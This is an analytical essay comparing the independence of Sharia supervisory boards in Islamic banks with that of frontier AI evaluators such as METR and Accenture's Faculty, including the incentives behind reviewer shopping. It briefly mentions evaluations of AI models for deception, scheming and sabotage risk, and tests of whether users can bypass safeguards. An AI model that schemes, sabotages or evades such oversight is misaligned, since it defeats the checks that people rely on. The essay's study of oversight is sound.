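# Evaluator shopping and captured reviewers: what religious-compliance boards show about the independence of AI auditors

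## How Sharia boards and AI evaluators are chosen, paid and used

A Sharia supervisory board is a panel of scholars of Islamic law who decide whether a bank's products comply with that law and later check that the bank has kept to what they approved. An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold up. In both cases, outsiders rely on the reviewer's verdict, but the firm under review usually picks the reviewer and often pays the fee. When a firm both chooses and pays its reviewers, the arrangement is called client-pays review. Company audits are a familiar example, since a business hires the auditors who sign off its accounts.

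### Why an Islamic bank needs a certifier

Islamic law forbids *riba*, which *Ensuring Shariah Compliance in Islamic Financial Institutions* (Alduaij, 2020) translates as usury. Islamic banks generally take it to mean any interest on a loan, so they have to earn their money by trading, leasing or taking a share of a business's profits. If a customer wants a $20,000 car, a conventional bank lends the money at interest. An Islamic bank can buy the car and sell it to the customer for $22,000, payable in monthly instalments, under a contract called *murabaha*. The extra $2,000 is profit on a sale, though the customer may pay the same each month as on a conventional loan.

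Whether the sale is lawful depends on details the customer never sees, such as whether the bank owned the car before selling it. Economists call a promise that the sale is lawful a credence claim, because the buyer cannot check it even after using the product. Depositors can tell whether an Islamic bank paid out a profit, but they cannot trace that profit back through thousands of contracts, and few have the legal training to judge the contracts.

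Depositors seem to care whether their bank follows Sharia. Hasan (2011), in *Sharīah Governance in Islamic Financial Institutions*, cites earlier research on 468 depositors in Bahrain, Bangladesh and Sudan, 81.4% of whom said they would move their money out of a bank that broke Sharia. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of what people would do, but there is also an example from the market. Kleinwort Benson, a London investment bank, launched an Islamic unit trust in 1986. According to the account Hasan relays, it failed partly because investors had reservations about a fund without a Sharia board.

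A fatwa is a scholar's opinion on a point of Islamic law. In banking, the point is usually whether a product is permissible. For example, a bank might ask the scholars on its Sharia board whether it may charge customers who pay late. They might answer that it may, provided it gives the money to charity rather than keeping it as income.

Sukuk are certificates that serve the purpose of bonds but avoid interest. A company that wants to raise $100 million might sell an office block to an entity created only for the deal, which funds the purchase by selling certificates to investors. The company then rents the building back, and the investors receive the rent. After five years, the company buys the building back and the investors' capital is returned. The payments are much like a bond's, but the investors have a claim to the building and its rent.

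Tawarruq means buying a commodity on credit and selling it at once for cash. A customer who needs $10,000 buys that much copper from the bank for $11,000, due in a year, and immediately sells the copper to a trader for $10,000. The customer now has $10,000 and owes $11,000, the same as with a 10% loan. Scholars disagree about whether this is acceptable. The Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists attached to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, declared tawarruq impermissible in April 2009. Hasan notes that banks were offering it widely at the time.

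### One product's path through a Sharia board

The earliest Islamic banks, such as Dubai Islamic Bank, which opened in 1975, had no Sharia boards. Faisal Islamic Bank of Egypt set up the first formal one in 1976. By the time of Hasan's study, the most common arrangement was a separate board for each institution, typically with three to six members. Some groups used a single board for all their companies, and a small firm could buy advice from a Sharia advisory firm or from one scholar. Malaysia, Indonesia, Brunei, Pakistan and Sudan also had national boards, which set policy for the industry and tried to make rulings consistent.

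Hasan divides the work on a product into eight steps, six before customers can buy it and two afterwards. At a bank that wants to offer the tawarruq arrangement described above, staff propose the product and make a preliminary analysis of the Sharia questions. Lawyers draft the contracts. The scholars then review the documents, give a ruling and have the bank circulate it to the departments concerned. Periodic reviews and an annual review follow the launch.

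How much attention a Sharia board gives a file depends on the bank. Hasan sent a questionnaire to Islamic financial institutions in Malaysia, the Gulf and the United Kingdom. The percentages in the results are multiples of one thirty-fifth, so the sample was probably 35 institutions, and a single answer shifts a figure by almost three points. Boards met monthly at 37.1% of the institutions and quarterly at 22.8%. Just over half of the institutions sent out the agenda a week ahead. Someone from the bank's internal Sharia compliance unit attended board meetings at 77.1% of institutions, and someone from the product department did at 34.2%.

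The scholars can approve the proposal, reject it or ask for changes. With tawarruq, they might require that the bank own the copper before selling it and that the final buyer be unconnected to the original supplier. The lawyers would then redraft the contracts and bring them back to the board. Boards reached decisions by consensus at 45.7% of institutions and by simple majority at 31.4%. Once the board issues its fatwa, the bank's staff must follow it. AAOIFI, the main standard-setter for Islamic finance, treats a board's rulings as binding on the bank. Opinions from an outside advisory firm are not binding.

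A fatwa covers the product as the scholars saw it on paper, so someone still has to check whether the bank actually buys the copper. Under the AAOIFI standards that Hasan describes, management is responsible for complying, and the Sharia board forms an opinion on whether it did. The bank's own internal reviewers do much of the checking, report to the directors and send the Sharia board a copy. If management and the internal reviewers disagree, the Sharia board decides. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Shari’a Governance* (2016), a consultation draft, split the system into four parts: the Sharia board, an internal advisory function, an internal Sharia audit and an independent external audit.

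Institutions have not followed the standards consistently. Hasan cites a survey of 69 institutions by the Islamic Financial Services Board, a body that writes guidance for regulators, in which more than 90% carried out some kind of Sharia review but most did not review their products. In Hasan's own sample, a fifth of institutions did not give their Sharia board access to all documents and records, even though the board has to vouch for them at the end of the year.

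A Sharia board reports to the public through an annual report, which AAOIFI requires the bank to publish with its own. In Hasan's survey, 68.5% of institutions required a Sharia report, and the same share included a declaration of compliance in it. Only 31.4% described what the board had done during the year, and the same share made its rulings public. Some regulators have since tightened the procedure. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Guidance Note Re Annual Shari'ah Report of Internal Shari'ah Supervision Committee* (2020) requires each bank's Sharia committee to fill in a template that includes a disclosure about the committee's independence. The bank submits the report to a national authority within two months of the year's end and presents it to shareholders.

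If a review finds income from a forbidden transaction, the bank usually gives that money to charity. A board's approval does not always settle a dispute in court, however. Hasan recounts a 2009 English case in which Blom Developments Bank had placed a deposit with The Investment Dar, a Kuwaiti company, under an arrangement that the company's own Sharia board had authorised. When payment fell due, the company refused to pay and argued that the deposit broke Sharia and was therefore void. The court held that the question was arguable enough to need a trial.

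### Who appoints, pays and dismisses the scholars

Under AAOIFI's older standard, from 1997, shareholders formally appoint and dismiss the scholars at the annual general meeting, on the recommendation of the board of directors. Shareholders may let the directors set the scholars' pay. Directors and significant shareholders may not sit on the Sharia board. A comparison by COMCEC (2021), the economic committee of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, describes the same division of powers under AAOIFI and finds that the Islamic Financial Services Board's guidance does not cover appointment, termination or pay. In December 2024 AAOIFI (2024) approved new governance standards, including one on the appointment and composition of Sharia boards.

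National rules often follow this pattern. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Shari'a Governance* (2017) requires every Bahraini Islamic bank to have at least three scholars, whom the shareholders approve on the directors' recommendation. Jordan also restricts dismissal, which two thirds of the directors must vote for and the shareholders' assembly must endorse. At the time of Hasan's study, Pakistan let the directors appoint scholars at domestic banks and the management appoint them at foreign banks with Islamic subsidiaries.

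In practice directors had the larger say. Hasan asked who approved the appointment and dismissal of scholars and allowed more than one answer.

| Who decides | Approves appointment and dismissal | Sets the scholars' pay |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | 74.2% | 60% |
| Shareholders | 40% | 2.8% |
| Management | 5.7% | 22.8% |

Government had a part in appointments at another 11.4% of institutions. Directors and shareholders overlap in the figures, as they would where directors nominate members and shareholders vote on them, so the figures do not show that directors alone chose three quarters of the boards. The evidence on pay is clearer, since directors or managers set it at almost every institution that answered. The most common term of office was two years, at 45.7% of institutions, so a scholar who wanted to stay on would need the bank's goodwill fairly often.

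In Malaysia, directors made most Sharia board appointments, but no appointment or dismissal could take effect without the central bank's approval. Shareholders played a bigger role in the Gulf.

Many customers of Islamic banks hold investment accounts, which share in the bank's profits and can lose money if its investments do badly. These customers carry some of an owner's risk, but Hasan points out that they have no vote at shareholders' meetings, so they have no say in choosing the scholars they rely on.

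### Testing AI models before release

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also make promises that their customers cannot check. A developer might state that its model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and a customer could not verify that by using the model for a month. Much of the evidence is confidential, some of it for good reason, and interpreting it takes an expert. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem and is the fullest survey of outside assessment as it stood in January 2026. Several of its contributors work for evaluators, so they know the practice first-hand and have a stake in its growth.

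They define evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to judge whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets a standard.

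The most common form of outside work on unreleased models is testing shortly before release. The company's own staff first measure whether the model has crossed a danger threshold in the company's safety policy. The company then decides whether to bring in outsiders, when to do so, and how deep their work should go. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, lists three things outsiders can do for its members. They can confirm the company's own tests by rerunning them or checking the reasoning. They can study the question with their own methods, which includes trying to break the safeguards as a criminal would. Or they can supply expertise the company lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist helps design a test, which makes them more like contractors than judges.

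How much an evaluator can learn depends on their access to the model. Most get black-box access, which means they send the model questions and study the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the written reasoning it produces before answering. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the model's internal numbers. Brundage and colleagues found that grey-box and white-box access were very limited. Evaluators seldom have more than a few weeks and often have only days, and developers sometimes update the model during testing.

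Such testing has led developers to fix safety problems that the British and American government institutes found in unreleased models. But AI evaluation has no real counterpart to the fatwa. An evaluator normally reports what the model did during testing, often without stated criteria for passing or failing, and the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The public learns of the results mainly through the system card, a document that a developer publishes about a model, usually at release. It describes the model's abilities, behaviour and risks and how they were tested, and it may also report the findings of outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues found the passages on outside evaluators sparse and inconsistent. Some cards named the evaluators and others mentioned them only in general terms, often without enough detail to show how they had tested. Google DeepMind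 frequently referred to outside testers without naming them. Evaluators sometimes publish their own reports, if their contracts allow it.

### Who the AI evaluators are

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field has a few hundred full-time staff worldwide, most of them in specialised non-profits and government institutes. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research tests for deception and scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. SecureBio assesses biological risks, Irregular works on security, and Transluce favours methods that examine a model's internal workings. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test whether users can use prompts to bypass a model's safeguards.

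The leading government evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has far fewer resources. Both have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, in some cases with deeper access than private evaluators usually get. Public money pays for their work, but they too have needed the developer's cooperation to see a model early.

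Private evaluators receive both philanthropic grants and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues call the second source "auditee pays." The client-pays model therefore describes AI evaluation less fully than it describes Islamic banking. An evaluator funded by grants does not depend on the developer for income, but it still depends on the developer for access to the unreleased model, and probably to the next one. The two sides negotiate a new confidential contract each time, covering scope, access and publication rights. Participation is voluntary, although developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to outside evaluation where they can find a qualified assessor.

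### Audits and embedded evaluation

An audit covers the company as well as the model. An auditor might ask who can override a safety decision, whether thieves could copy the model, or how the company handles systems it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues held that, as of January 2026, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist by their full definition. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they equate with the best current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which they consider not yet technically possible.

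They count METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic report among the first audits at the lowest level. The report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage. METR examined Anthropic's method and evidence, including test results, information about how the company was using the models, and descriptions of the safeguards. OpenAI tried something similar with gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. Outside reviewers read drafts of the risk assessment and recommended changes before publication. In both cases the reviewers were judging the developer's written argument, which is a different task from testing a model.

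An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer for a period, with access close to an employee's, and can in principle read internal documents, question staff and watch how decisions are made. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed access comparable to a trusted engineer's as a future goal. The most extensive arrangements they knew of at the time gave much less access. They consisted of remote testing, a limited set of internal documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model that refuse fewer requests, private assurances from the company on specific points, and a single staff interview.

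### The two kinds of reviewer side by side

Practice varies within both fields, and the entries give the usual case.

| | Sharia supervisory board | AI evaluator or auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Shareholders, on the directors' recommendation, under AAOIFI's rules; in practice directors have the larger say | The developer, which also controls access to unreleased models |
| Who pays | The bank, with directors usually setting the amount | Developers and philanthropic donors for private evaluators; taxpayers for government institutes |
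| What the reviewer judges | Whether contracts and the bank's conduct comply with Islamic law | A model's dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards; less often, a developer's claims and practices |
| Who sees the verdict | The bank sees each ruling; shareholders and the public usually see a yearly declaration of compliance | The developer sees the findings; the public sees what the system card includes or the contract lets the evaluator publish |
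| What follows a refusal | The bank must change or drop the product where the board's rulings bind it | Nothing automatic; the developer decides whether to fix the problem, delay the model or release it |

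## What independence means when the client pays

A reviewer is independent of a firm to the extent that the firm cannot influence the verdict. Influence of that kind rarely leaves a trace, so outsiders usually have to look at the routes it could take. Four questions cover the main ones:

- Who appoints the reviewer, and who can dismiss it?
- Who pays the reviewer?
- Does the reviewer judge its own earlier advice?
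- Who controls the evidence the reviewer sees and the findings it publishes?

A reviewer can be independent in one respect but not in another. An evaluator funded by charitable grants, for example, may still need the developer's permission to publish its findings.

Accountants also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Reviewers are independent in fact if outside pressures do not affect their judgement. They are independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would see no good reason to doubt their impartiality. An auditor whose brother runs the client's finance department may be fair but still not appear independent. Another auditor may have no visible ties to a client but treat it leniently in the hope of a job there.

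The appearance of independence matters a great deal for credence claims, because depositors have little to judge by except the scholars' names and circumstances. The four questions are also about circumstances, and the answers show where pressure could come from. To find out whether reviewers yielded to that pressure, we would have to compare their verdicts with the truth, which is seldom possible.

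### A Sharia board that certifies its own advice

Hasan's survey found that banks usually choose and pay their scholars, but the Sharia board's formal position within the bank varies. In *Islamic Banking Regulation and Supervision*, an International Monetary Fund survey, Song and Oosthuizen (2014) asked regulators where the board sits in a bank's structure. Five regulators placed it under the shareholders' assembly, two under the board of directors, and eight described it as free-standing.

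The question about earlier advice is harder for Sharia boards, because giving advice is a large part of their job. In the tawarruq example, the scholars who asked for changes to the draft contracts and then approved the product also sign the year-end declaration of compliance.

If the bank ignored the advice and never bought any copper, the scholars have no special reason to hide it, since the fault is the bank's. But if the advice was poor, and a stricter jurist would call the product a disguised loan even with the changes, the scholars could report the problem only by admitting that they had approved a flawed design. Combining advice with certification therefore harms the review of a product's design more than the review of whether staff followed the rules.

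*External Shari'ah Audit Report* (2016), by the International Shari'ah Research Academy for Islamic Finance and the Islamic Finance Council UK, asks whether scholars were auditing products they had designed and approved themselves. It also notes that boards rely mostly on the bank's internal compliance unit for the year-end opinion. If both are true, the scholars are judging their own advice using evidence that the bank's employees gathered.

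It helps to involve scholars early because changing a draft contract is much cheaper than unwinding a product that thousands of customers have bought, and because a scholar who helped with the draft understands it better than an outsider would. Reformers therefore tend to propose that scholars keep advising and that someone else do the audit.

In the milder version, the Sharia board continues to advise and issue rulings, and an outside auditor checks whether the bank's transactions, including the copper purchases, followed those rulings. The auditor doesn't examine the rulings themselves, because it takes them as the standard.

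In *Sharia Supervisory Board in Islamic Banks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, Al Amer (2018) goes further and proposes abolishing the boards. A national body would have sole authority to issue Sharia standards. Specialised Sharia firms would audit banks against those standards, much as accounting firms audit accounts, and a regulator would oversee the system. One argument for a single auditor is that shareholders could otherwise receive contradictory opinions from the board and the outside firm.

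Under Al Amer's plan, nobody would certify a product they had helped to design. But if each bank still hired and paid its own Sharia firm, the firm would have the same reason to please the bank as the scholars have now, so much would depend on the regulator.

### Garas's survey of conflicts of interest

*The conflicts of interest inside the Shari'a supervisory board* (Garas, 2012) provides some evidence on which ties matter. Garas sent a questionnaire to the shareholders, directors and Sharia board members of every Islamic financial institution in the six Gulf Cooperation Council countries. He then used regression, a statistical method for relating an outcome to several possible causes, to test which of six factors were associated with conflicts of interest on the Sharia boards.

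| Factor | Related to conflicts of interest? |
|---|---|
| A scholar's executive position | Yes |
| Relations between scholars and directors | Yes |
| Membership of the boards of Islamic funds | Yes |
| Membership of the boards of sukuk issuers | Yes |
| Scholars' pay | No significant relation |
| Membership of the boards of companies trading in capital markets | No significant relation |

The result on pay is only weak evidence in favour of client-pays review. Almost every scholar in the Gulf receives a fee from the bank, so a survey there can at most compare scholars whose pay differs in amount or form, and includes hardly any whom the bank does not pay. If a fee of any size biased judgement equally, Garas would still have found no relation with pay. The answers also came from people inside the institutions, some of them describing their own conflicts, and the survey did not test whether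 any ruling was wrong.

The finding about directors is more informative. It suggests that personal and working relationships deserve as much attention as fees, so it is also relevant to AI evaluators that take no fees.

### METR takes no fees but needs access

As of November 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, was funded mainly by donations and said it had not accepted funding from AI companies. It also turned down donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. A small part of its income came from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

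The rule is expensive to keep. Elizabeth Barnes of METR says the organisation needs staff who might otherwise work at the leading developers, so it has to compete with those developers on pay. Donors have covered the cost so far. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation for their work rather than refuse payment, with a conflict-of-interest policy to manage the risk. Relying on donors also has risks, since donors can lose interest or have views about what an evaluator ought to find.

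Developers give METR access to their models and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text they use to measure and bill model use. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably buy many of those tokens if a developer stopped supplying them, but only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model.

Developers have leverage over METR because they control its appointment. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. A bank supervisor's authority comes from the law, so the bank cannot remove the supervisor.

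METR also has a mild form of the problem that Sharia boards' earlier advice creates. It prototyped a method for tying developers' safeguards to measurements of what a model can do, and many developers later adopted policies based on the idea. When METR judges how well such a policy is working, it is partly judging an approach it helped invent. This conflict is much weaker than if METR had drafted one company's policy and then certified it, but METR may still be slower than an outsider to conclude that the whole approach is mistaken.

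METR has more freedom to publish its conclusions than its evidence. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and could publish its conclusions without a company veto. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic could still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

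The two reports are compatible, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how the terms can work in practice. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore knew that much of the support for METR's conclusions was missing, but they could not weigh it themselves.

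Critics have focused on the appearance of independence. Gyges points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to step aside from judging Anthropic.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped links between AI companies, the charities that fund AI safety work and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. He found that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Under METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially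 less trust" in an assessment. Bak-Coleman suggests applying this test to an imaginary case in which oil companies' investors fund charities that support an environmental inspector.

Both critics make a reasonable case that METR falls short on the appearance of independence. But neither shows that a friendship or a donor changed a finding, and METR has published reports unwelcome to Anthropic.

### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

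On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting company, would provide embedded evaluators. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty's staff are to test the models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They are also to assess whether the models behave as intended and check the safeguards.

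Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. We can't tell from these investment figures how much Anthropic will pay Accenture in fees. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reported that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the news.

Anthropic chose this evaluator and will fund its work directly, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. When it announced the funding, the company said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which yet exists. It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

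Accenture's other business with Anthropic may matter more than the fee. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc describes this as the tool's largest deployment. The companies also agreed to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture that would design new products around Claude.

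Accenture earns money by helping other companies use the model that it evaluates. If its evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude's safeguards, publishing the finding could annoy Anthropic and alarm the clients to whom Accenture's consultants were selling Claude. Paying for the evaluation from a pooled fund would mean that Accenture no longer relied on Anthropic for its fee, but publishing the flaw could still hurt its consulting business.

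In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's criteria for independence. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets these criteria depends on what counts as dependence. Accenture's revenue in its 2025 financial year was nearly $70 billion. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of that revenue. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client far more easily than a small evaluator could, but the managers who run its Claude business might see that business as most of their job.

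### How client payment could bias a verdict

The argument against client-pays review has several premises, and it is easier to assess with each one stated separately.

1. The reviewer wants to keep the client's business.
2. The client can take that business away.
3. The client prefers a favourable verdict to an accurate one.
4. The reviewer expects an unfavourable verdict to put the business at risk.
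5. The reviewer has room to lean towards the client without anyone noticing.
6. What the reviewer would gain by leaning outweighs what it would lose if someone found out.

If all six hold, the reviewer has a reason to give more favourable verdicts than the evidence supports. A little arithmetic shows how they fit together. Let *V* be the value of the client's future business and *p* the extra chance of losing it after an honest but unfavourable verdict. Let *L* be what the reviewer would lose if someone exposed a false verdict, and *q* the chance of exposure. In money terms, leaning towards the client pays when

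*pV* > *qL*.

Suppose a client is worth $1 million to a reviewer, and an honest failing verdict raises the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. The expected cost of honesty is then $300,000. If a false pass has a 2% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the reviewer $10 million, the expected cost of dishonesty is $200,000, so the reviewer is better off financially issuing the false pass. If the chance of discovery doubles to 4%, the expected cost of dishonesty rises to $400,000, and the reviewer is better off being honest even though the client still pays.

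The formula leaves out conscience, and many reviewers would refuse to give a false verdict at any price. But the pressure can influence a verdict without making the reviewer lie. A scholar choosing between two respectable legal opinions, or an evaluator deciding whether a test result is worrying or merely odd, may find the convenient reading more persuasive without noticing why.

Payment appears only in *V*. It gives the client leverage because the client can also end the arrangement, which makes *p* greater than zero. If a regulator assigned a reviewer for a fixed term and billed the firm, the firm would pay for the review but have very little power over it. METR receives no fee, but a developer still has leverage over it because METR values access to the next model and the developer can refuse it.

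The premise that clients prefer favourable verdicts to accurate ones can also be challenged. A developer might want to hear about dangerous flaws before release, and a devout bank owner might want strict scholars. But even these clients may prefer to hear bad news in private, so the premise is more likely to hold for published verdicts than for confidential advice.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

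The best test of the argument comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system, and the rest stayed under the old one.

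| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it agreed with the auditor | A central pool, at a fixed price |
| Checks on the auditor | No routine repeat measurements | Technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Auditors' pay depended on accuracy in the second year |

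The researchers also had technicians repeat measurements at plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

The researchers found that auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, across the pollutants checked. Under the new system, false reports were about 80% less common, which puts the rate near 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully on the plants in the reformed group, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest people.

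Average pollution in the reformed group also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The fall was modest compared with the change in reporting, but it suggests that firms behave differently when they expect an accurate report to reach someone who can punish them.

The experiment shows that a system in which clients chose and paid their reviewers produced false reports on a large scale, and that changing the system fixed most of the problem. It cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because other things changed at the same time. Random assignment stopped the plant from rewarding a lenient auditor with more work, lowering *p*. Repeat measurements raised the chance of exposure, *q*. Linking pay to accuracy gave auditors something to lose from a false report,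 raising *L*. The fixed fee may also have paid for careful measurements that a cheap audit would have skipped.

The researchers would have seen the same difference between the two groups if the central pool had no effect and the repeat measurements caused all of it. Isolating the effect of payment would take another group of plants that still chose their own auditors and faced the same checks as before, with the only change being that a pool paid the fee. Testing every combination of the four reforms would take sixteen groups. The accuracy payments began only in the second year, so comparing the two years gives a hint about their effect, but other things may also have changed between the years.

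The auditors in Gujarat were also measuring something physical, and a technician could return with an instrument and find that the reported number was wrong. Nobody can check a disputed fatwa that way, and only some AI evaluations are easy to repeat, so the checks that helped in Gujarat would be harder to copy in either field.

### Financial auditors and their paying clients

One objection is that companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, yet investors worldwide rely on the results. If payment by the client made reviews unreliable, nobody should trust audited accounts.

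Some evidence supports the objection. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied American companies in financial distress. They found no significant link between how much an auditor earned from a company, particularly by selling it other services, and the auditor's willingness to warn investors that the company might fail. However, their study has the same limitation as Garas's survey. Every company in it paid its own auditor, so it compared larger fees with smaller ones and could not show what would happen if someone else paid.

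Financial auditing has also had major failures. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron, an American energy company, and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year, after years of misleading accounts that Andersen had approved. Enron's fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a reviewer's size does not guarantee its independence, and the same caution applies to Accenture's 0.3%.

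The better answer to the objection is that financial auditing has rules aimed at the other premises. After Enron, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. At companies listed on American stock exchanges, a committee of independent directors now hires and oversees the auditor, so the executives who prepared the accounts have less power to punish an honest one. The partner in charge must hand the audit over to another partner after five years. A public board inspects audit firms' work and can penalise them, and investors can sue. Detailed accounting standards also make it harder for auditors to favour the client unnoticed. Listed companies must be audited, although they can replace a strict auditor.

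The Act also stops an audit firm from selling most kinds of consulting to a company whose accounts it audits. For example, a firm may not design a client's financial systems and then audit the numbers they produce. Unless a national regulator has imposed a comparable rule, a Sharia board can certify a product it helped to design. No comparable rule stops Accenture from building a business around Claude while it evaluates Claude's safety.

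## Reviewer shopping: choosing who gives the verdict

Reviewer shopping means choosing a reviewer, a scope or a result to publish because it is favourable. If some reviewers are stricter than others, a firm can seek a favourable verdict without pressuring anyone. It can look for a reviewer who already holds the convenient view, and that reviewer may be sincere.

In Islamic finance, reviewer shopping is usually called fatwa shopping. A bank that shops changes which scholar's opinion counts without changing what any scholar thinks. People often use the term more loosely. IslamicMarkets' *Shariah Supervisory Board*, for example, applies it to bank managers who use their influence over the scholars they employ to get more acceptable opinions. Because those managers are pressuring scholars already in post, this is closer to capture, a lasting bias in a reviewer's judgement.

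### Five forms of shopping

The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Form | At an Islamic bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a lenient reviewer | Appointing scholars whose published opinions already accept tawarruq | Hiring an evaluator known for mild reports |
| Asking several and keeping the best answer | Showing draft contracts to four scholars and engaging the one who approves | Commissioning several private assessments and relying on the most reassuring |
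| Narrowing the scope | Asking whether the contracts are valid, but not whether any copper changes hands | Asking for a test of the model's safeguards in English only |
| Publishing selectively | Announcing the approval without a board member's dissent | Describing one evaluator's findings in the system card and omitting another's |
| Changing reviewer after the fact | Letting a strict scholar's two-year term lapse | Inviting a different evaluator to test the next model after a critical report |

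A developer can get a favourable report even from a strict reviewer by narrowing the scope of the review. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls and agrees a narrow scope. The tests go well, and customers may read the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in clients wanting thorough work, but her example doesn't depend on anyone being lenient or dishonest.

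Firms also do all of these things for good reasons. An evaluator with two weeks cannot test everything, and a bank may replace a scholar because he never answers letters. The definition depends on the firm's motive, which outsiders can rarely see. A practical substitute is to ask whether the firm would have kept the same reviewer and published the result if the verdict had gone the other way. If it would have, it was not shopping.

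### The arithmetic of asking again

Let *a* be the chance that a reviewer approves a bad product, and suppose the firm asks *n* reviewers who judge independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them approves is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

If *a* is 0.2, each reviewer has an 80% chance of refusing a bad product. The chance that five in a row refuse it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of at least one approval. So even if reviewers are fairly good, a firm willing to ask five of them will usually get its bad product approved.

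Real reviewers are not independent, since they study the same texts and read each other's opinions. Suppose that on a share *c* of products all the reviewers would give the same verdict, perhaps because a written rule settles the matter, and that they judge the rest independently. The chance of at least one approval is then

*ca* + (1 − *c*)[1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ].

With *c* at one half and five reviewers, this comes to 0.5 × 20% plus 0.5 × 67%, or about 44%.

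| Reviewers asked | They judge independently | They agree on half of products | They always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% | 20% |

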